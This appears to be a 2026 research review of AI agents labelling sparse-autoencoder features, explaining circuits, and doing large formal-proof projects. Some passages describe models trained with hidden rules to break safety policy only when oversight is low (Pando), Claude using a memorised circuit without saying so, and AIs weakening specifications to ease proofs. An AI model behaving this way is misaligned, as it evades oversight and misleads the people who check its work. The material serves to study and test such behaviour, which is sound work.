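These results suggest that the features can be labelled much better. The comparison with SAGE is somewhat biased towards the newer agent, which revised its labels using feedback from the same score used to judge it. The comparison also can't settle the argument about Delphi's scores, which measure something different.

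Liu and colleagues also tested what each feature made the model more likely to write. They had reliable descriptions of both input and output for 215 features, and for 70.7% of these the two descriptions differed in meaning. A feature that responded to tourism promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responded to the word "progress" but promoted British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection.

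A label based only on the text that activates the feature would be misleading here. Someone who strengthened the "progress" feature to make a model write about progress might get British English instead. Such a label may be enough for a monitor that only has to recognise a topic. Explaining a circuit requires labels for both the feature's input and its output, because the next component in the circuit receives that output.

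### Searching for a feature

Safety researchers often start with a concept, such as deception, and need to find a feature for it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on this. Each agent had to search 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger Google model, for the one that best matched a given concept. The 20 tasks covered concepts such as Portuguese, cats, tax filings and reports of clinical symptoms.

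An agent could write test passages and see which features activated, then had to submit one feature. Tan and colleagues scored it on how well it separated passages about the concept from other passages, and how prominent it was among all the features active on the concept. They also amplified the feature and had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's writing expressed the concept. If T is that rating, and T₀ is the higher of the ratings without steering and with a random direction, then:

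steering score = 100 × (T − T₀) / 4, or 0 if T is lower than T₀

| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from other text | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Prominence | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 (by definition) |
| Steering | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

A separation score of 93 means that a passage about the concept activated the feature more strongly than a control passage about 96% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, one candidate responded strongly to sentences about cats. The agent then tested it on "Copycat killer", which activated it even more strongly. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

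The models also made basic mistakes in reading their results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote good tests but submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on the English control than on the Portuguese sentence. GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that result as negligible.

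The gap between agents and experts is probably smaller than the scores suggest. Tan and colleagues used the scoring passages to check most of the expert features, which gave those features an advantage. The agents also had no steering tool, so they couldn't test how well a feature steered before submitting it. A different feature can also be just as useful as the reference without matching it. On Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the passages perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, but it scored only 64 overall, compared with the expert's 95, because it activated more weakly.

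Newer models will probably do better, since scores on the benchmark closely followed the models' general ability. Each search had a limit of one hour, but nobody measured how long the experts took, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how much AI speeds up the work.

### The cost of 131,000 labels

The prices in these studies make it possible to estimate the cost of labelling every feature in a dictionary of this size. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature:

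131,072 × $0.39 ≈ $51,000

131,072 × $1.70 ≈ $223,000

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi with Llama, labels only | $0.0002 | $26 |
| Delphi with Llama, labels plus detection and fuzzing | $0.013 | $1,700 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent, depending on the model | $0.006–$0.124 | $800–$16,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39–$1.70 | $51,000–$223,000 |

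These are rough estimates because the studies used different models and prices change quickly. They also cover only one layer, and Gemma-2-9B has 42. Labelling a dictionary of this size for all of them would cost between $2.1 million and $9.4 million with the most expensive agent.

Human labelling would still cost far more than even the most expensive agent, and Delphi's cost is negligible by comparison. If a researcher needs half an hour per feature and costs $150 an hour, labelling one layer would take about 33 working years and cost $9.8 million. Making AI labels even cheaper would hardly speed up a project.

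With Delphi, scoring a label by detection and fuzzing costs about 60 times as much as writing it. Labelling and scoring produce 131,072 short descriptions, each with an estimate of how well it predicts activations. These scores are only a proxy for faithfulness. They don't establish that the network uses the features as described, or that the autoencoder captured everything important in the layer.

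Spending $223,000 to run an agent on every feature makes little sense when its labels are often easier to read than Delphi's but score no better. EleutherAI suggested using cheap labels to find the few relevant features, then using agents to investigate them more carefully. Running Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent on 200 features would cost at most $340.

Researchers would still need to check the labels that their conclusions depend on. If 38% of Delphi's 131,072 labels are inadequate, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, that is about 50,000 inadequate labels. If an explanation of a circuit relies on ten labels, and each independently has a 62% chance of being adequate, the chance that all ten are adequate is 0.62^10, or less than 1%.

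## Experiments in explaining circuits with AI agents

A circuit explanation needs good labels for features, and it also claims that some features cause others to activate and that together they produce the network's answer. Researchers test these claims by changing activations inside the network. In 2026, language models became good at drafting circuit explanations, and one tedious step that had taken a researcher hours could be done for cents. The models are much less reliable at testing whether a draft is right.

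### What a circuit claim predicts

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas answers "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and later work found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The proposed explanation is that some components link "Dallas" to Texas, while others make the model name a capital.

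If this claim is right, removing the components that call for a capital should make the model answer with the state instead of its capital, and removing those that recall Texas should make it less sure of Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *ADAG* on Llama, which normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they set the "capital" group to zero, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. When they set the "Dallas, Texas" group to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%.

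The first result is what we would expect if the claim were true. The second fits the claim only partly, because Austin was still the most likely answer, so other components probably carry information about Texas too. Backups like this make interventions hard to interpret, because when removing a component changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant or another component may have compensated for its loss.

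### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while a model processed one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that several of the 2026 studies build on.

The researchers first train a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what part of a layer does to its input, so it can replace that part. When transcoder features replaced the original components, an 18-layer model still chose the same next token about half the time, on prompts where it had been right but not very confident. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's error back in so that the outputs match exactly, and they hold the model's attention fixed.

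The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product. If a_s is the activation of the source feature and w is the strength of its connection to the target feature:

influence = a_s × w

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. A program calculates them for every connected pair, which can mean millions of connections even for a short prompt. It then removes the least important features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, which explain 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds may remain, so researchers label them and group those with similar roles.

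Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate that the sum is roughly 92. The model answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

They tested this by reversing the activations of the "ends in 6" features. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore seems right about the separate paths but doesn't fully explain how the model combines them.

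Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, when a model completed the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word acted mainly through attention.

### Finding components and grouping them

Circuit analysis involves finding the relevant components and explaining what they do, and claims that AI can automate it often treat these two tasks as one. Since 2023, programs have done much of the finding without an agent that reasons in words. Early programs tested connections by removing them one at a time and kept those that affected the output, while later ones estimate many effects at once. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) train one network on many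 models and tasks to predict which connections belong to a circuit.

Explaining the components begins with grouping them. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groups they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave feature descriptions to GPT-5 mini and asked it to form groups, add the remaining features in batches and tidy up the result. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Their method cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

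Patel and colleagues compared the AI's groups of features with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model a group's description and ten features, and asked it to pick the one that belonged to the group. It chose correctly 81% of the time for AI groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. But this test favours groups of features with similar meanings, and people sometimes group features for other reasons. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, for example, features for "digital" matter only because the word starts with D.

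The method also found a group representing the middle step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known structure.

Cheap grouping also lets researchers search many graphs for surprises. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text. At 5 cents each, that would cost about $50, while annotating them by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another model chose ten for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, features about rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, and the model being studied went on to write about a fork of the Flathead River. This suggests that it was planning ahead, but someone still has to test that.

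### When an intervention contradicts a label

Arora and colleagues group neurons by which input words activate them and which outputs they promote, then have language models describe each group. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the AI's descriptions of inputs predicted the neurons' behaviour about as well as an expert's, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. For outputs, the AI scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The researchers kept the best of the AI's 20 attempts at each description, which gave it an advantage.

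They then studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama to tell a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Suppressing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as expected from the label. But suppressing another group, "medication safety deflection", lowered it to 0%, and doubling that group's activations raised it to 38%. Judging by the second label, both changes should have had the opposite effect, so someone who amplified this group to make the model safer would have made it give harmful advice more often.

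*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods that use a network's connections to write better labels. One of them, WeightLens, finds words that should activate a feature from its weights, then runs each word through the network and keeps those that activate the feature. It needs no separate language model or collection of text. It produced validated descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the remaining features probably depend on context.

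CircuitLens handles such features by tracing which earlier words contributed to an activation and which later words the feature promoted. A language model then describes the feature using only those words. One feature activated on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly produced phrases such as "the basis of". But changing a single feature rarely moved the output in the direction its description implied, whichever method was used to generate the description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the network and suggest testing groups of features instead.

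### Agents that test their own explanations

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that explains known circuits. Rather than only labelling each component, HyVE runs code to observe its activations, hypothesizes a role for it and designs an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total.

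Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings were already known. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had made by compiling short programs into networks and retraining them to look more natural. One of the transformers calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", with one component detecting each "x" and another doing the averaging. The circuits have 163 components in total, or about two each.

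| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role, out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Circuit's overall task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2, on 17 components) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
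| Components fully explained in a Llama-3-8B circuit (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 1 | not tested |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common role would score 44%. The description scores are a better guide, and they are much lower.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at designing tests for them. People rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three commercial models averaged 1.94 out of 2. The tests were weaker. In one case, an agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to test this by disabling part of the component and checking whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the component mattered, but not that it combined information.

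GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Many of the failures were ordinary programming errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, but better programming alone won't fix a test that checks the wrong claim.

An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's validation stage, Gemini still identified 69% of the tasks, down from 83%, and GPT-5.4 lost only three percentage points. They also gave 31 circuits to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

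The final row of the table comes from a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Gemini had been best at identifying tasks in the artificial circuits but was wrong about seven of the ten components here. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the answer was visible in that component's activations. Only interventions could show that some of these components were redundant. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models reliably, but the reversal suggests that results on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

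### Whether circuit tracing helps with a safety question

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) takes a more practical approach, testing whether agents can use a circuit to answer questions that matter. Its system of agents takes a question in ordinary language and answers it by following connections through an attribution graph. The agents matched or beat task-specific methods that didn't use the graph on all three tasks tested: detecting when a probe relies on irrelevant features, extracting knowledge that a model had learned to conceal, and finding internal changes that jailbreak a model.

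This is encouraging because success at these tasks doesn't depend on an explanation sounding right. But it doesn't show how much the graph contributed, since a capable agent might have done well with other information instead.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules, such as breaking a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a copy's decisions and tried to infer the rule, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. A second model then used the inferred rule to predict other decisions.

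For copies that had not learned to explain their decisions, the predictions were right 75.0% of the time without any tool and 73.3% with circuit tracing, a difference well within the margin of error. A simpler method, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the answer, raised accuracy to 79.7%. Circuit tracing also didn't reliably help with copies that gave misleading explanations.

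Zhong and colleagues gave the model fixed output for the ten decisions, whereas Circuit Oracle's agents could explore the graph and run interventions. The transcoders also came from a public set for the original Gemma model, so they may have missed what the copies learned later. Better tools might therefore still help, but the experiment does show that a circuit graph alone is not enough to make an AI better at predicting a model's behaviour.

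### Why agreement with published explanations is a weak test

Most real circuits have no known correct explanation, so researchers often check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as a published human study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six published circuits and then investigated what the agreement meant.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It examined one component at a time, proposed several hypotheses and chose its own experiments, making an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. To score the results, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the groups in the original paper. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read the results of a fixed set of experiments and explained them in one go.

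Part of the problem is that there were few answers to choose from. The six papers each describe between two and seven groups, so on the circuit with only two, a random match would be right half the time.

The human explanations could also be wrong. One paper described an attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

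Claude had also memorised at least one of the circuits. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude could list the circuit's attention heads and their roles without running any experiments. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology, so a reader would probably not have noticed the memorisation. For another circuit, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one.

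To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially, which shows that Claude was using the experiments. The earlier stability is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been relying on memory or recognising the real pattern through the noise.

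### A test that needs no human answer

Haklay and colleagues propose checking an agent's groups against the network itself. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what information it passes on. They define the distance between the heads as the average change in the model's predictions over the two swaps.

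A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a negative score means a head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows averages over all heads in a circuit.

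| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

By this measure, both AI systems beat random grouping on every circuit but usually did worse than the experts. The scores varied a lot between runs, so a researcher could run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping, even without knowing the right answer.

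The swap test is a useful partial check, but it is much weaker than a proof assistant's kernel. It covers only attention heads and tests only how they are grouped, so an agent could group five heads correctly and still describe their function incorrectly. Even the published groups scored barely above zero on the coloured-objects circuit, so either that grouping is poor or the test fails to detect what the heads have in common. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

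### Which steps AI has sped up

The clearest time saving is in annotating attribution graphs, where a language model can replace an hour or two of human work. Agents can also propose plausible roles for components and write code to test them, but none of these studies timed researchers with and without an agent. Experts still need to give their attention to designing a test that could prove the explanation wrong and judging what its result means.

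The effect on a whole project depends mostly on that remaining work. Suppose, for illustration, that explaining a circuit takes 40 hours, including two for annotation. Making annotation instantaneous gives a speed-up of only 40/38, or about 1.05. If agents also halve the other 38 hours, the speed-up is 2.1, but it falls to 1.4 if a researcher then spends ten hours checking their experiments. *Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lange, 2026) describes a project to build agents that carry out the full cycle of hypotheses and interventions on behaviours that matter for safety. Such agents would save much more time if researchers could trust their tests without repeating them.

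## Case reports from large proof projects done with AI

Most benchmark problems come with a statement to prove. A large project also includes the work around the proofs, so it better shows how much AI can speed up formal verification as a whole. AI wrote most of the proofs in several large projects in 2026. The reported savings range from about fourfold to 350-fold, mainly because the projects got their specifications in different ways and counted people's time differently.

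### What proofs cost before AI

Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of code per person-year, a low rate even for formal verification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a median of roughly 2,558 verified lines per person-year for landmark projects, including seL4 and a verified C compiler. A 100,000-line program would take 39 person-years to verify at the median rate and 230 at seL4's. Kleppmann points out that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of verification, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs.

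In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that putting a one-page textbook proof into a proof assistant takes several days or even weeks, assuming the computer already has all the definitions.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, which turns one complex number into another:

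if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two ideas combine well in a toy problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might replace that technique.

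Claude then took over much of the mathematics. The replacement was a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed its length. For a sum that counts primes up to X, the chain has √X steps, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge saying that Claude made tens of contributions that left him in awe. Alpöge also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

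The work took about six weeks, but we can't calculate a speed-up from that because nobody knows how long people would have needed without AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, but they could have taken future AI into account, so their estimate isn't a baseline for work without AI. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so other researchers could not necessarily have done the same at the time.

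Fermat's Last Theorem allows a rough comparison between AI and human work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort since 2024 to put the existing proof into Lean, on a five-year grant. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents finished the same task in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which they used. Buzzard compiled the code himself, but he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The length of the grant doesn't measure how long the proof takes by hand, but AI clearly did in days what experts had expected to take years.

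### How others checked the proof in a day

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their joint statement, printed in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four reasons for their confidence. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library exactly matched Mathlib's formal statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the raw file, which contained no program that could interfere with them.

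Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a separate build on an offline machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the proof file. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Most of this work was computer time, including about 21 hours to compile the library on a powerful rented machine.

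People had to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are tiny compared with 17 million lines. They also didn't have to invent the statement. Mathematicians have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal version to Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Claude therefore could not make the problem easier by changing the specification. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI could speed up nearly all the remaining work.

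The checkers mattered because Lean has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short fake proof that Lean's editor marked as correct. The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a text. For a part at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

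This bug was outside the kernel. The fake proof relies on the assumption that Lean's compiler is correct, and anyone who asks Lean to list the proof's assumptions will see that one. The Riemann proof has no such assumption. A bug inside the kernel would be harder to notice, which is why several independent kernels are useful. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

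The kernels could still share mistakes because they all implement the same logic. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, reduce this risk because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, includes 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and about a dozen other checkers rejected all of them. But tenet-jvm, one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, also accepted one of the invalid proofs. Its acceptance alone would therefore be weaker evidence than acceptance by several checkers.

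### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof five days after the announcement. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read. The compact version has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Outside mathematicians checked it within a day or so and found no errors.

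Shortening the proof took more than deleting unused code. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers who tried this removed only about 8% of the lines, and the result never compiled. They also found that the final argument made up just 6.6% of the library. The rest consisted of tools the argument relied on, including established theory that Mathlib lacked.

Sernau's team expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across formerly separate files, and then compacted the result. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under human direction. The compact version builds in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

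This is promising for maintaining formal proofs, which used to take a lot of work. As long as the statement stays the same, an AI can rewrite everything below it and the checkers will catch any mistake. Anthropic's models may not be the only ones that can do this. One commenter says they had already redone about 70% of the proof, in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription when Anthropic's version came out.

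Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used three companies' AI tools to write an explanation for mathematicians, which by November 22 was 265 pages long and still incomplete. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Mathematicians want to understand the proof for its ideas, whereas someone who relies on a proof about a sandbox mainly needs the theorem to be true and to be the right theorem.

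### Software that comes with a specification

Software projects rarely have a statement to prove that experts settled long ago, but some can derive one from existing material. In the clearest example, Theorem Labs used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on proofs about programs, from Rocq to Lean. Each translation needed a proof that it meant the same as the original.

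The developers wrote a program, rocq-dove, that reads a Rocq statement and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so nobody had to write the 1,276 specifications by hand. An AI agent writes the Lean version, another program converts it back into Rocq, and the agent proves that the result is equivalent to the original. People have to review only the generator, however many statements they run it on.

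The developers had to define "equivalent" carefully. Two types of data count as equivalent if there are functions that convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This definition would be far too weak for theorems because it makes all true statements equivalent, so an AI could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "1 = 1". The developers therefore also required the parts of the two statements to correspond. A mistake like this in the generator could have spoiled many of the specifications at once, but people would need to find and fix it only once.

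The agents translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. Six very difficult statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. The agents needed to work in small pieces, using earlier translations that had already passed the check. No agent that had to handle more than nine dependencies at once succeeded.

Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three months for the translation and 2.5 person-years for the proofs. Its speed-up figure of over 350 is the proof estimate divided by 15 hours. Nobody did the task by hand for comparison. The proof estimate may come from the median rate for earlier projects, since at that rate, 2,558 lines a year, 6,000 lines of Rocq would take 2.3 years. Those projects involved different kinds of proof, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

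The 15 hours also cover only the six hard statements. If building the generator took F hours and each project takes m hours after that, the human time per project, over n projects, is:

time per project = F/n + m

If F were 500 hours and m were 15, the speed-up would be about 10 for a single project, not 350, but about 80 over ten similar projects. The method therefore saves the most time when many projects can share a generator. This approach works for translating, optimising or reorganising existing code, where the old program defines what the new one should do. However, the new program will also reproduce any mistake in the old one, such as a security hole in a faithfully translated sandbox.

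In cryptography, specifications can also come from published standards, which define exactly what most algorithms must compute. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in the programming language Rust. According to a presentation on Lean's website, a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves it correct. Engineers don't have to write their code in a special style, and the proofs have to be updated as the engineers optimise the code for new hardware.

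The presentation quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." If so, proof no longer delays the engineers, which is a big change from seL4. But Ho is comparing proving with programming, not proving with AI against proving without it, and the presentation doesn't report the hours spent on either. Aeneas and better conventional automation may explain much of the speed.

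A similar project used specifications that already existed in Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes proofs about production cryptographic code for the Ethereum Foundation. The specifications came from libraries of formal cryptography, and the AI provers Aristotle and Aleph proved that the code met them. Using existing specifications reduces the chance that an AI will weaken one to make its own proof easier.

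Verification tools may slow down larger projects. Before anyone can prove a program correct, a generator has to break the code and its specification into many small theorems. With Lean's standard framework, the time this takes grows faster than the length of the program. Lean's developers are building a replacement because they expect the current framework to be too slow for verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal. AI may help write such tools, but projects will still need them even if models get better at writing proofs.

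### Software that needs a new specification

The most useful estimate of time saved comes from Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents unsafe uses of memory. The project involved 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days. Sergey estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, which is a speed-up of 3.9 to 4.7 times, assuming 21 working days a month.

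Claude handled repairs, routine cases and repeated patterns, but new proof strategies still required human insight. For example, reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days. The baseline is again an estimate, but the 27 days cover the whole project rather than only the hours when the AI got stuck. Models have improved since, so a similar project might go faster now.

In GitHub's Lean Squad, AI agents study a codebase, decide what to prove, and write both the specifications and the Lean proofs. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that the agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

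The number of theorems is hard to interpret because an agent that chooses its own theorems can choose easy ones. An agent may also write a specification that describes what the code does instead of what it should do, which makes any bug part of the specification. The autopilot bugs are better evidence. Developers can confirm a bug in the real code without trusting the specification that led to it, and finding one shows that at least some of the specifications did more than describe the code. GitHub gives no figure for the speed-up. Reviewing 1,200 theorems at ten minutes each would take people 200 hours.

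Such a review might find gaps like those in a theorem about zlib, a widely used compression library. A general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean without help and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, if the result fits within a size limit. This property is important, but a program that compressed nothing and returned its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed files. The AI's version passed zlib's test suite as well, and such tests can catch failures that the theorem allows.

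### How far to trust the reported speed-ups

| Project | Who supplied the specification | Reported speed-up | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib contributors, following the 1859 conjecture | None | Alpöge, at Anthropic; outside groups confirmed the proof |
| lf-lean | A generator that people designed | Over 350: estimated human time divided by hands-on hours | Theorem Labs, about its own project |
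| SymCrypt | Published standards define most algorithms, but someone has to put them into Lean | None, only the remark about verifying faster than writing | Son Ho of the SymCrypt team, through Lean |
| Move borrow checker | Sergey, who formalised the checker | About 4 to 5: estimated months divided by working days | Lean, from Sergey's account |
| Lean Squad | AI agents | None, only "near-zero" human labour | GitHub, about its own project |

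Outsiders can check the proofs in these reports much more easily than the time savings. Anyone with the code can run it through a proof assistant's kernel, as dozens of people did for the Riemann hypothesis. The time savings depend on an estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI, which no one can verify, and most of these reports come from organisations that make or sell the tools.

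Failed projects also tend to go unreported. Suppose that 20 teams each try a project that would take 100 days by hand. For ten of them, AI makes the work ten times faster, and for the other ten it makes no difference. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see a speed-up of 10. But the 20 projects took 1,100 days in total instead of 2,000, a speed-up of only 1.8. Nobody knows what proportion of projects fail, so nobody can correct the published figures for it.

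The teams also chose tasks that suited the method. The textbook came with formal statements in Rocq, cryptography has exact standards, and the Riemann hypothesis was one of the best-understood open questions in mathematics. None of these projects turned a vague worry, such as that an AI system might send data out of its test environment, into a specification.

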